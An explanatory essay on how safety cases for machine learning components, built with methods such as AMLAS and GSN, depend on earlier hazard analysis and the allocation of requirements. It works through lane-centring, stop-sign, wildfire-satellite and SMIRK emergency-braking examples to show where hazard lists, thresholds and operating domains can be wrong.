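# How safety cases for machine learning components depend on earlier hazard analysis

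## Safety cases, hazards and requirements

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The operator of a nuclear plant writes one to show a regulator why the plant should be allowed to run, and a car maker may write one for a self-driving vehicle. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system have to show how they meet it, since they know the system best.

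Driverless cars now come under the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them mostly because they look sensible, and that the practice can become mere paperwork. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this risk.

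Large systems often have more than one safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence advises projects to reconcile a subsystem's safety case with the case for the whole system (*Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). Here, a component safety case covers one machine learning component, such as the software that finds lane markings in a car's camera images, while the wider safety case covers the whole vehicle. The component safety case's only claim is that the component meets the safety requirements its developers received. Somebody had to work out those requirements before the developers started, and any mistakes in that work weaken the component safety case.

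### Writing the argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram of labelled boxes. Take a lane-centring system, which steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. A very small argument for it might run:

- Claim: the lane-centring system controls every hazard on the project's hazard list.
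- Context and assumption: motorways in daylight; the list contains all credible hazards.
- Evidence: a test report for each hazard.

In the diagram, the claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. The evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle that contains only a reference to the report. Context defines what the claim covers. The assumption is drawn as an oval marked with an A. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". It applies to everything beneath the claim without being repeated there, so an engineer who reads only the test reports at the bottom may never see it.

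SCSC uses the assumption about credible hazards in the second line as a standard example. A team can support that assumption with a confidence argument, which is a separate argument for why the hazard list should be trusted. SCSC points out that drawing an argument as a diagram does not make its contents true.

"Motorways in daylight" is a crude statement of the operating domain, the defined conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. (Many engineers call it the operational design domain.) A proper statement would also cover speeds, weather, the state of the road markings and so on. The limits of the domain are easy to get wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the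 rental cars all disabled themselves, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could drag them off. No device had malfunctioned, but the designers had evidently not considered ferries.

### From a hazard to a number

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In hazard analysis, engineers identify hazards, their causes and their risk before anyone sets requirements. Engineers at the Volpe center, working with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a hazard analysis of a generic lane-centring system and found five hazards for the vehicle. The first is that the system steers too little while it is engaged and the car leaves its lane. This may cause no harm on an empty road with a wide shoulder, but it may kill people if there is a lorry alongside.

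The analysts then rated the risk by the method in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronics. They put each hazard into a class for severity (how badly people could be hurt, S0 to S3), exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure matters, E0 to E4) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avoid the harm, C0 to C3). A table converts the three classes into a rating. The lowest rating is "quality management", for which ordinary good practice is enough, followed by four safety integrity levels from A to D. If none of the classes is zero, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10, the maximum, gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives quality management.

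Controllability depends on people, so the hazard ratings changed when the analysts changed their assumptions about drivers. For cars designed to keep the driver attentive, they rated the five hazards between B and D. When they allowed for a driver who had stopped watching the road, they rated all five D, although the lane-centring functions were the same. They based their judgement about drivers partly on reports of people misusing such systems.

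The team writes a system safety requirement for each hazard, which car engineers call a safety goal. For the first hazard, the requirement would be roughly that the system shall keep the car in its lane while engaged. The requirement has the same rating as the hazard. Engineers then divide the requirement among the parts of the system, which here are the camera and its lane detector, the controller that computes the steering correction, and the steering itself. Each part's share is called its allocated safety requirement. NHTSA's study produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones in this way.

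The study deliberately did not specify a particular design, so the figures for the last step are illustrative. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. If the controller and steering need 0.8 seconds to bring it back, one second is left for the lane detector. The detector's allocated safety requirement is therefore that it must not lose a lane marking for one second or longer.

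The machine learning model processes only images, so engineers must restate the requirement once more, this time in terms of frames. With a camera that takes 20 frames a second, the ML safety requirement becomes a limit on how often the model may miss a visible marking in 20 consecutive frames, anywhere in the operating domain. Engineers can measure that on recorded footage. But the number 20 depends on all the earlier figures. If roadworks narrow the lane or the car drifts faster on a bend, one second is too long.

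### Ways of looking for hazards

The rating procedure above is the core of hazard analysis and risk assessment, the standard method for road vehicles. Analysts pair each hazard with driving situations, rate each pair and keep the worst rating. NHTSA's analysts used 48 situations, built from the car's speed, the type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present. They left out weather and light, which was reasonable because they were studying malfunctions of the electronics and had expressly put perception failures and poor lighting out of scope. But a team that reused their list for a camera-based lane detector would also leave out weather and light, even though such a detector has trouble with low sun in the lens. Because of such gaps, the car industry has a second standard, ISO 21448, which counts hazards that come from insufficient specification or performance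 as well as those from failures (ISO, 2022).

Failure mode analysis works from the bottom up. The analyst lists each function of the system, asks how it could fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the vehicle. The analyst then identifies possible causes and, once there is a design to examine, assesses how likely each cause is and whether anything would detect it. The method is better suited to parts that break than to problems in how working parts interact.

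STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from control. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that issue commands and receive feedback, and then looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen:

- the controller does not give a command that the situation needs;
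- it gives one that the situation makes dangerous;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long.

*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the simple example of a computer that shifts a car into park while the car is moving.

Lane centring provides a less obvious example. Some systems on the market switch themselves off when the driver stops paying attention. NHTSA's analysts listed this as an unsafe control action because it can leave neither the system nor the driver steering, even though nothing has broken. They had also run a more traditional analysis, which applies prompts such as "less than intended" to each function, and it gave five hazards. STPA gave a sixth, the absence of any steering input, which they then merged into the hazard of a botched handover between driver and system.

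### Meeting a requirement and having the right one

The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to include evidence of verification, which checks that the system meets its safety requirements, and separate evidence of validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones. Validation includes showing that the requirements came from a thorough analysis and correspond to the system as built.

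Software can meet its requirements and still contribute to a fatal accident, as happened at Warsaw in September 1993, though that case did not involve machine learning. An airliner's thrust reversers are dangerous if they deploy in the air, so the Airbus A320's software blocked them until the aircraft was on the ground. It checked for signs such as a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. A Lufthansa A320 landed in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that its wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The reversers did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Thomas (2018) stresses that the software worked exactly as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2, which suggests that the requirement needed correcting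 but does not identify an error in any particular step of the analysis behind it.

Engineers sometimes know about a problem but leave it out of the requirements. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

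Tests come from requirements, so a component can pass every test and still be unsafe in its system. For example, the lane detector's developers could have received a simpler ML safety requirement, to find the marking in 95% of frames. A detector that fails in low sun for three seconds of every minute and works perfectly otherwise finds the marking in exactly 95% of frames, so it would pass, but the car could drift over the line during those three seconds. The danger arises because real misses cluster. If they were random, the chance of 20 in a row starting at any given frame would be negligible, at 0.05 to the power 20, or about one in 10²⁶.

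Careful developers can catch a mistake in translating an allocated safety requirement into ML safety requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives two common ways to validate ML safety requirements, which are review by experts in the field and simulation of the whole system with a component that meets the requirements. Both check whether the ML safety requirements adequately reflect the allocated one, so they can miss a mistake in the allocated requirement itself. AMLAS, the York method for component safety cases that the paper sets out, lists the correctness of the allocated requirements as an explicit assumption, labelled A1.1.

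### What changes when the component learns from data

For conventional software, a team writes down what the program should do in each case, so a reviewer can read the document and notice that it doesn't mention roadworks. In machine learning, according to Paterson and colleagues, representative data sets typically replace the detailed specification. Teams still write requirements, and experts still list the conditions the model must handle, such as rain, fog and glare. But the examples define the finer detail of correct behaviour, and no reviewer can look through a million images to work out which case is missing.

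An omission from the hazard analysis also affects both the training data and the verification data. Under AMLAS, developers derive their data requirements from the ML safety requirements, then use them to assemble the data for training, internal testing and final verification. If the hazard analysis never considered roadworks, where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones, nobody asks for footage of them. The model does not learn which lines to follow, and the verification data is likely to lack roadworks too, so verification is unlikely to reveal the problem. Developers keep verification images separate from training images to make the test independent of the training, but both sets still depend on the conditions listed in the hazard analysis.

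The omission is likely but not certain, because footage from ordinary driving may well include some roadworks by accident. Even then, the labellers would have no rule for which lines count, and the roadworks frames would have a tiny effect on the score. If 200 frames in a million-frame test set show roadworks and the model gets them all wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

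## What the component argument assumes: a stop-sign detector

Developers apply AMLAS after the hazard analysis. They start with a list of system safety requirements and build a component safety case in six stages: scoping, ML safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. The first two stages connect the component to the rest of the system, and Paterson and colleagues work through them for a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs.

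The example car has a video camera. The machine learning component is an object detector, which draws a box around each object in each frame and gives the box a label such as "stop sign". Its results go into a database of nearby objects, along with information from other sensors. A separate decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

### The claim and its conditions

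The top claim of the component safety case, labelled G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Four context items fix what those words refer to:

- C1.1 describes the operating environment;
- C1.2 describes the system and its architecture;
- C1.3 describes the component;
- C1.4 lists the safety requirements allocated to the component.

In practice, each item refers to a document, such as a numbered architecture report. The developers then argue for G1.1 in two parts, one about how they developed the component and one about how they installed it in the car. The scoping assumption, A1.1, is attached to G1.1, so everything beneath that claim depends on the assumption.

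A1.1 is worded more loosely in the diagrams than in the text around them. In the diagram in the original manual, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) wrote that the earlier safety work "has identified" the component's requirements. The 2025 paper's diagram uses the same wording. Read literally, that is true of any project that has a list of requirements, even if the requirements are wrong. The text of the 2025 paper adds "correctly", and the 2021 text also makes clear that the assumption is about correctness.

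A more important difference is who has to back up the assumption. The 2021 manual tells developers that the wider safety case should contain a full argument, with evidence, for the system safety requirements. The 2025 paper doesn't give this instruction when it describes scoping, though much later it says that developers have to combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system, such as SACE or ISO 21448.

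There are two good reasons to leave the matter to the wider safety case. First, only people who know the whole design can judge how much the machine learning component has to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an additional, conventional source of the same information can reduce this, and so can a human who supervises the component. For the stop-sign detector, the additional source could be a map of stop signs carried in the car. Second, the allocated safety requirements are not yet specific to machine learning. They would be the same if a conventional program detected the signs, so expertise in training models is of limited help in checking them.

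The price of this division of labour is that G1.1 can be true of a detector that makes the car dangerous.

### From missed signs to a single score

Paterson and colleagues work out how good the detector must be by starting from the number of stop signs the car may acceptably miss in 1,000 miles. That number could come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the frame rate and the rules in the decision component determine how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The car must also detect the sign from far enough away to stop without harsh braking, and that distance depends on the car's top speed and how well it brakes in bad conditions.

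The authors give no figures for these steps, but they arrive at three allocated safety requirements:

- SR1: the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where there is none shall be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

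SR3 is there because a sign applies only to some of the traffic. If the detector misjudges the position of a sign for an exit road, the car might stop suddenly on a motorway.

SR1 can be read in more than one way. If the 95% applies to all frames pooled together, a detector could meet it by finding nineteen of every twenty signs in every frame and missing the twentieth entirely. A car that passed 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss ten of them, which no careful driver would do. So a team could start with a sensible limit on missed signs and then write a requirement, as a percentage of frames, that doesn't enforce it.

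In the second stage of AMLAS, the developers translate the three requirements into terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence to each box it draws. If the developers accept boxes with lower confidence, the detector finds more of the real signs (higher recall), but a larger share of its boxes are usually wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the true box enough, measured by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The "mean" is taken over types of object, so it makes no difference when stop signs are the only type.

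The resulting ML safety requirement, MLR1, is that the mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. A second requirement, MLR2, extends this to a range of operating conditions.

The argument then splits into claim G2.2, that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements, and claim G2.3, that those requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones. G2.3 matters because a model can reach the required score and still fail an allocated requirement. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, misses it in the other 10% and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90. It meets MLR1 but fails SR1 by five percentage points. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must justify the threshold by showing that a model that meets it also meets all three allocated requirements. A reviewer who checked this would reject 0.90, or at least ask for a separate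 limit on missed signs.

Position is harder because the overlap between two boxes in an image is a poor guide to distance along the road. A sign 80 metres away looks only 1.5% narrower than the same sign at 78.8 metres, so two boxes that correspond to a distance error of 1.2 metres can overlap by 97%. Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the images and show that any overlap bad enough to break MLR1 also breaks SR3. Safety requires the converse, that any error large enough to break SR3 also breaks MLR1.

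A careful check of G2.3 can find both problems, because both arise in translating the safety requirements into MLR1. The check compares MLR1 with SR1, SR2 and SR3, so it doesn't test whether the 80 metres, the 1% and the 1.2 metres are themselves right. Of the two usual validation methods, simulation has some chance of finding errors in these figures. If the developers simulate a whole car with a detector that just meets the requirements, and the car runs past a stop line, they have evidence that SR1 itself may be inadequate. But they would have to simulate a fast enough approach, and they are likely to take their scenarios from the same description of the environment that was used to derive the 80 metres.

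### Whether 80 metres is far enough

Paterson and colleagues do not state a speed or a braking rate, so the following figures are illustrative. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a steady rate *a* after a reaction time *t* stops in a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). The table assumes a reaction time of one second, which covers the whole delay between the first good frame and the brakes taking hold.

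| Speed | Braking rate | Stopping distance | Compared with 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 65 m | 15 m to spare |
| 50 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 96 m | 16 m too far |
| 60 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 133 m | 53 m too far |
| 40 mph | 2.5 m/s² | 82 m | 2 m too far |

At the higher braking rate, 80 metres is enough to stop from speeds up to about 45 mph. At 50 mph, a car whose detector picks up the sign at exactly 80 metres is still doing about 23 mph when it reaches the line, even though the detector has fully met SR1. Improving the detector to 100% of frames within 80 metres would not prevent the overrun, because SR1 does not require detection any earlier.

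The 80-metre figure may still be right for a car that keeps to 40 mph on dry roads. But the example is set in the UK, where the limit on most rural single carriageways is 60 mph, and a reader of the component safety case can't tell which speed the system engineers assumed unless they recorded it in the context items.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a detector of "No Entry" signs at airports, which warns pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area. The paper states a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres a second), braking of 6 m/s², a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. By the formula above, the pilot needs 66 metres to react and stop, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds of taxiing, for the system to decide whether to warn the pilot. Because these assumptions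 are written down, an engineer could see that the detection distance had to change if an airport allowed faster taxiing.

### Eighteen false detections a minute

SR2 requires a false positive rate below 1% for each frame. At 30 frames a second, or 1,800 a minute, a detector that only just meets SR2 reports a nonexistent stop sign about 18 times a minute. (The stop-sign arithmetic here and below is again illustrative.) A car that braked every time would endanger the traffic behind it, so safety depends on a rule in the decision component about when to act on a detection. That component is outside G1.1.

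A simple rule would be to ignore a stop sign until it appears in three consecutive frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false detections in a row starting at any given frame would be 0.01 cubed, or one in a million. At 1,800 frames a minute, the car would then brake for an imaginary sign about once every nine hours of driving, and the rule would delay braking for a real sign by only a tenth of a second.

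Successive frames are nearly the same picture, however, so their errors are not independent. Paterson and colleagues mention trees and advertising boards as things a detector might take for a stop sign, and an advertising board stays in view while the car drives towards it. Suppose each mistake lasts two seconds, or 60 frames. A detector with 18 false frames a minute would make one such mistake every three minutes and twenty seconds, and the three-frame rule would let all of them through. Requiring a full second of agreement would still let them through, and at 40 mph the car would travel 18 metres in that second, more than the 15 metres it had to spare.

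Missed detections also persist, as with the lane detector that fails in low sun. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute changes in error over time to causes such as blinding sun and shadows, and argue that one long gap in detection may matter more than the average error over the same period. In their driving simulations, objects switched at random between detected and undetected. They separately set the share of time an object went undetected, which SR1 limits, and the average length of each gap, which it does not.

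Pai's calculation shows how much the chance of failure can depend on whether misses are independent. The system checks 12 images and confirms a sign if it is detected in at least 6 of them. The safety target is at most 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of failure (seven or more misses) is about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. If instead whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the chance of failure is 1 in 10, or 500 times the target. Real misses fall somewhere between these two cases, and an engineer can't work out where from the 10% figure alone.

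One remedy is to state requirements in terms of sequences of errors. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that safety cases for automated driving tend to have a crash rate at the top and a detector's score at the bottom, with no argument connecting them. For each system hazard, they describe the driving situation and the pattern of perception errors that would cause a crash in it, then limit how often that pattern may occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method to a car that has stopped in the road ahead. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and by the paper's calculation five more misses lead to a collision. A limit on runs of 14 misses is therefore directly related to the crash, unlike a requirement for detection in 95% of frames. But the method starts from hazards that analysts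 have already found, so it improves the translation of hazards into component requirements but leaves A1.1 unchanged.

### Five ways the assumption can be false

Most simply, the hazard analysis can miss a hazard. SR1, SR2 and SR3 deal with signs that the detector misses, falsely detects or puts in the wrong place. All three suit a sign on a post. But at roadworks, a worker may turn a hand-held board to "stop" when the car is 30 metres away. A detector that recognises the board instantly has met its requirements even if the car cannot stop in time.

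Such omissions happen. Pai reviewed an earlier safety assessment of the airport system, which listed false alerts as a malfunction but treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alerting function. Because a system in full working order can still fail to alert the pilot, Pai added the missing alert as a separate malfunction. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that its designers had not identified, such as a correct diagnosis with an incomplete map of the affected tissue. NHS advice on using AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, warns that mistakes at this point carry through to every later stage, and that a project team is unlikely to identify the right hazards if it consults only engineers and safety staff. It recommends including clinicians, who know how patients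 actually move through a hospital.

A team can also find a hazard and underrate its risk. The target in Pai's example is fairly lenient because the failure counts as "minor", the aviation category for events such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. That rating depends on having a pilot who is also looking for the signs and needs the alert only as a backup. If an airline later used the detector on an aircraft that taxied itself, the rating would no longer hold. The rule of 6 images in 12 and the limit of 10% misses both come from that target, so both would be too weak, but the detector would still pass its tests.

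Some requirements address the right hazard but fail to control it, as SR1 does at 50 mph. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) appears to contain another example. It applies all six stages of AMLAS to ACTIONS, a design for eight small satellites that photograph the ground, look for fires with an on-board neural network and send text alerts to the emergency services. (The mission was simulated, according to a developer quoted on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page.) One of the two hazards is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist. To control it, the developers required the service to produce no more false alarms than NASA's existing service, FIRMS, and set the limit at 52 a month. But FIRMS averages 52 a month across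 the whole United States, and the new service was to cover Oregon. As written, the requirement allows as many false alarms for one state as FIRMS produces for the whole country.

A sound system requirement can also be allocated to the wrong part of the system, or to no part. SR2 works only if the decision component filters out false detections. If that component's developers never received a requirement to do so, both teams can meet all their requirements and the car can still brake for advertising boards.

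ACTIONS shows how reasonable an allocation can look. The wildfire service had four safety requirements:

- locate a fire to within 200 metres;
- inform the emergency services within three hours of its start;
- identify 95% of the fires that the satellites photograph;
- stay within the limit on false alarms.

The developers allocated three of these in part to the machine learning component, but not the three-hour limit. Hawkins and colleagues say that factors such as how often a satellite passes over and how long communication takes dominate that requirement. That is fair, but the neural network's miss rate also affects how late the alerts are, because a fire missed on one pass goes unreported until a satellite passes over again. The wider safety case would have to account for that extra delay.

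The words "that the satellites photograph" also limit what the component is responsible for. The component processes one frame every five seconds. In that time a satellite moves about 36 kilometres over the ground, but a frame is at most 32.5 kilometres long. If the satellites take pictures no faster than the component processes them, each pass misses a strip of ground between frames. A fire in that strip does not count against the component, so the safety case for the whole service has to account for it.

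The last way is to get the operating domain wrong. The description of the environment belongs to C1.1, not A1.1, but the requirements come from it, so an error in the description produces an error in the requirements. Paterson and colleagues say it may be appropriate to support each context item with a confidence argument, but they leave these arguments out of their diagram to keep it readable. Their example list of conditions for MLR2 covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects that hide up to half of it. The list does not include snow, and wet snow can cover a sign completely.

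The component's developers are sometimes the first people who can notice such an error. In an illustrative plot, Paterson and colleagues show the detector's score falling as simulated fog thickens, dropping below 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5 on their scale. Whether that is acceptable depends on how thick the fog gets where the car will drive, which the test doesn't measure. Both the 2021 manual and the car industry's newer specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, provide for developers to report such problems. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to report new failure modes to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) likewise includes, among the aims of setting AI safety requirements, specifying the AI system's limitations so that developers can escalate them to the team building the system around it. The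 detector's developers could report the fog result, but they would have no comparable result for snow, since they had no reason to test for it.

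## A published safety case for emergency braking: SMIRK

Paterson and colleagues used the stop-sign detector to explain AMLAS, whereas SMIRK is a working program that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. Anyone can inspect the safety case for its machine learning component, along with the code, the images and the test reports. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set out the full argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and they believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS independently of the team that developed it.

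SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the work, tells users never to put it in a real vehicle. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, paid about SEK 6.1 million towards the project between April 2020 and March 2022, according to its *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

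A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. For each object, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians.

If the network finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses that part and rebuilds it, and a poor copy suggests that the object is unlike those in the training data. A few simple rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. The team calls the second network and the rules a "safety cage". The component safety case covers both networks and the rules, but not the radar or the brakes.

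Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very small operating domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even for this domain, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

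### Two hazards from one workshop

The team wrote a first requirements specification, then identified two hazards in an online workshop for hazard analysis and risk assessment. All six organisations behind the paper took part in the workshop: a research institute, a university and four companies.

- **Missed pedestrian:** SMIRK fails to brake for someone in the car's path. The team rated the severity very high, because the pedestrian could well die, and the controllability high, because the driver can still brake.
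- **Ghost braking:** SMIRK brakes when it should not. The team rated the severity high, because this can also kill, and the controllability very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The paper gives no exposure rating or safety integrity level, and it does not describe the driving situations behind the ratings it does give. Both omissions matter because the risk from a failure depends on the situation. A driver who is watching the road can react to a pedestrian the system misses, but emergency braking is most useful when the driver is not watching. NHTSA's lane-centring ratings changed for the same reason. Ghost braking is dangerous largely because of the traffic behind, and SMIRK's operating domain has no other traffic. The team may have assumed ordinary roads, which would be sensible, but a reader can't tell.

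### From the hazards to the figures

SMIRK's one system safety requirement is to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into two ML safety requirements. The first covers the "if" and requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds. The second covers the "only if" and requires it to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

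Both are narrower than the hazards they came from. If the radar fails to report a pedestrian, SMIRK never uses the camera image, and the machine learning component has still met its requirement. Similarly, the wildfire service's neural network was responsible only for fires that the satellites photographed. The paper lists no separate safety requirement for the radar.

Borg and colleagues use "ghost braking" to mean braking after mistaking something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone, for a pedestrian. The term does not cover braking for a real pedestrian who was about to stop at the roadside. That situation cannot arise in SMIRK's operating domain, where pedestrians never change speed, but on real roads people often walk up to the kerb and stop.

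The team then set six performance requirements. The table lists them with the results for the complete component, including the safety cage. The first five results come from images the developers had not used, and the last comes from tests of the whole system.

| Performance requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
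| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with no more than one miss, within 80 m | at least 99% | 97.7% |
| Error in position within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Processing speed | at least 10 frames a second | about 19 a second at worst |

Four robustness requirements add that the component must work throughout the operating domain, whatever a pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance.

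The fourth row limits misses that come in clusters, which the stop-sign detector's SR1 did not do. It is also the only row whose result falls short of the limit. Borg and colleagues state the requirement as 99% of sequences but test it against 97% in their results tables, and they do not explain the difference. They conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

### Two inherited numbers

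The team adapted most of these requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues' 2020 study of a system that detects pedestrians at crossings, but two of the most important numbers came from elsewhere.

The team took the four-second threshold from the design of an earlier pedestrian detection system, on which they modelled SMIRK. They confirmed the value during a research stay in Luxembourg, then checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The paper doesn't print the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce with an illustrative braking rate of 8 m/s². At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds but needs only 24 metres to stop. Four seconds is therefore early enough to brake for a pedestrian the radar has already detected at that distance.

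Full braking may start too early. With 54 metres to spare, an attentive driver would have almost three seconds to react before having to brake hard. In 16 of the 25 simulated tests with pedestrians, the car stayed at least 18 metres from the pedestrian throughout. A braking-distance calculation cannot show whether full braking at that point is reasonable, because it only tests whether the car can stop in time.

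The 93% figure came from an example in the AMLAS manual, where Hawkins and colleagues say that examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. This work showed that a detector could reach 93% and that SMIRK worked with the detector they had built. But that detector did much better than 93%, finding the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contained one. The team's own figure was lower because they divided correct detections by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. To validate 93%, they would have had to test the car with a detector that only just reached it.

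The 93% figure could not have come from the system safety requirement either. The AMLAS manual calls for such requirements to state how much risk is acceptable, as the stop-sign example did. SMIRK's requirement uses the phrase "if and only if", which allows no failures, so it gives no basis for choosing 93% over 90% or 99%.

### What supports the scoping assumption

The appendix sets out the safety argument stage by stage. There the team supports the scoping assumption, A1.1, by citing the short hazard analysis section, which lists the two hazards. That section gives the workshop's results but does not explain how the participants searched for hazards, which situations they considered or why they thought two hazards were enough.

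Under AMLAS, the full argument belongs in the wider safety case, but the project did not produce one. RISE explains in the code repository that the SMIRK safety case covers only the new problems that machine learning brings. For everything else, the project assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262. This is a fair way to limit a research project, but it means that nobody has yet argued for A1.1 in the detail that AMLAS expects.

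The team checked its documents in two Fagan inspections, which are formal reviews in which people read a document alone and then compare their findings. One inspection covered the requirements specification and the other covered the data specification. Each reviewer had a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise. After two weeks, the reviewers met online and went through the whole document. The lead authors then made corrections, and the reviewers who had raised the problems checked the fixes.

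The first inspection led to two new robustness requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance, which shows that inspections can find omissions as well as errors. But Borg and colleagues do not report a new hazard from either inspection. The reviewers came from the same organisations that had taken part in the workshop, so they may well have had the same blind spots as its participants. The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained (a technique called capture-recapture), but this concerned problems in the documents and could not show whether the hazard list was complete.

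An outsider would also find it hard to judge who contributed what. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project largely removed that information. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

### What the tests found

The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each. Three figures appeared in the development data and two in the internal test data. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, appeared in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification.

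As intended, the safety cage cut the detector's false positives within 80 metres from 330, which exceeded the limit of 0.1% per image, to 23. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct. Counting these detections as false positives confused newcomers to the project, and Borg and colleagues recommend training teams on what such scores mean.

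But the safety cage also rejected real pedestrians. It raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 involved the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The cage probably rejected him because he looked too different from the three figures in the development data.

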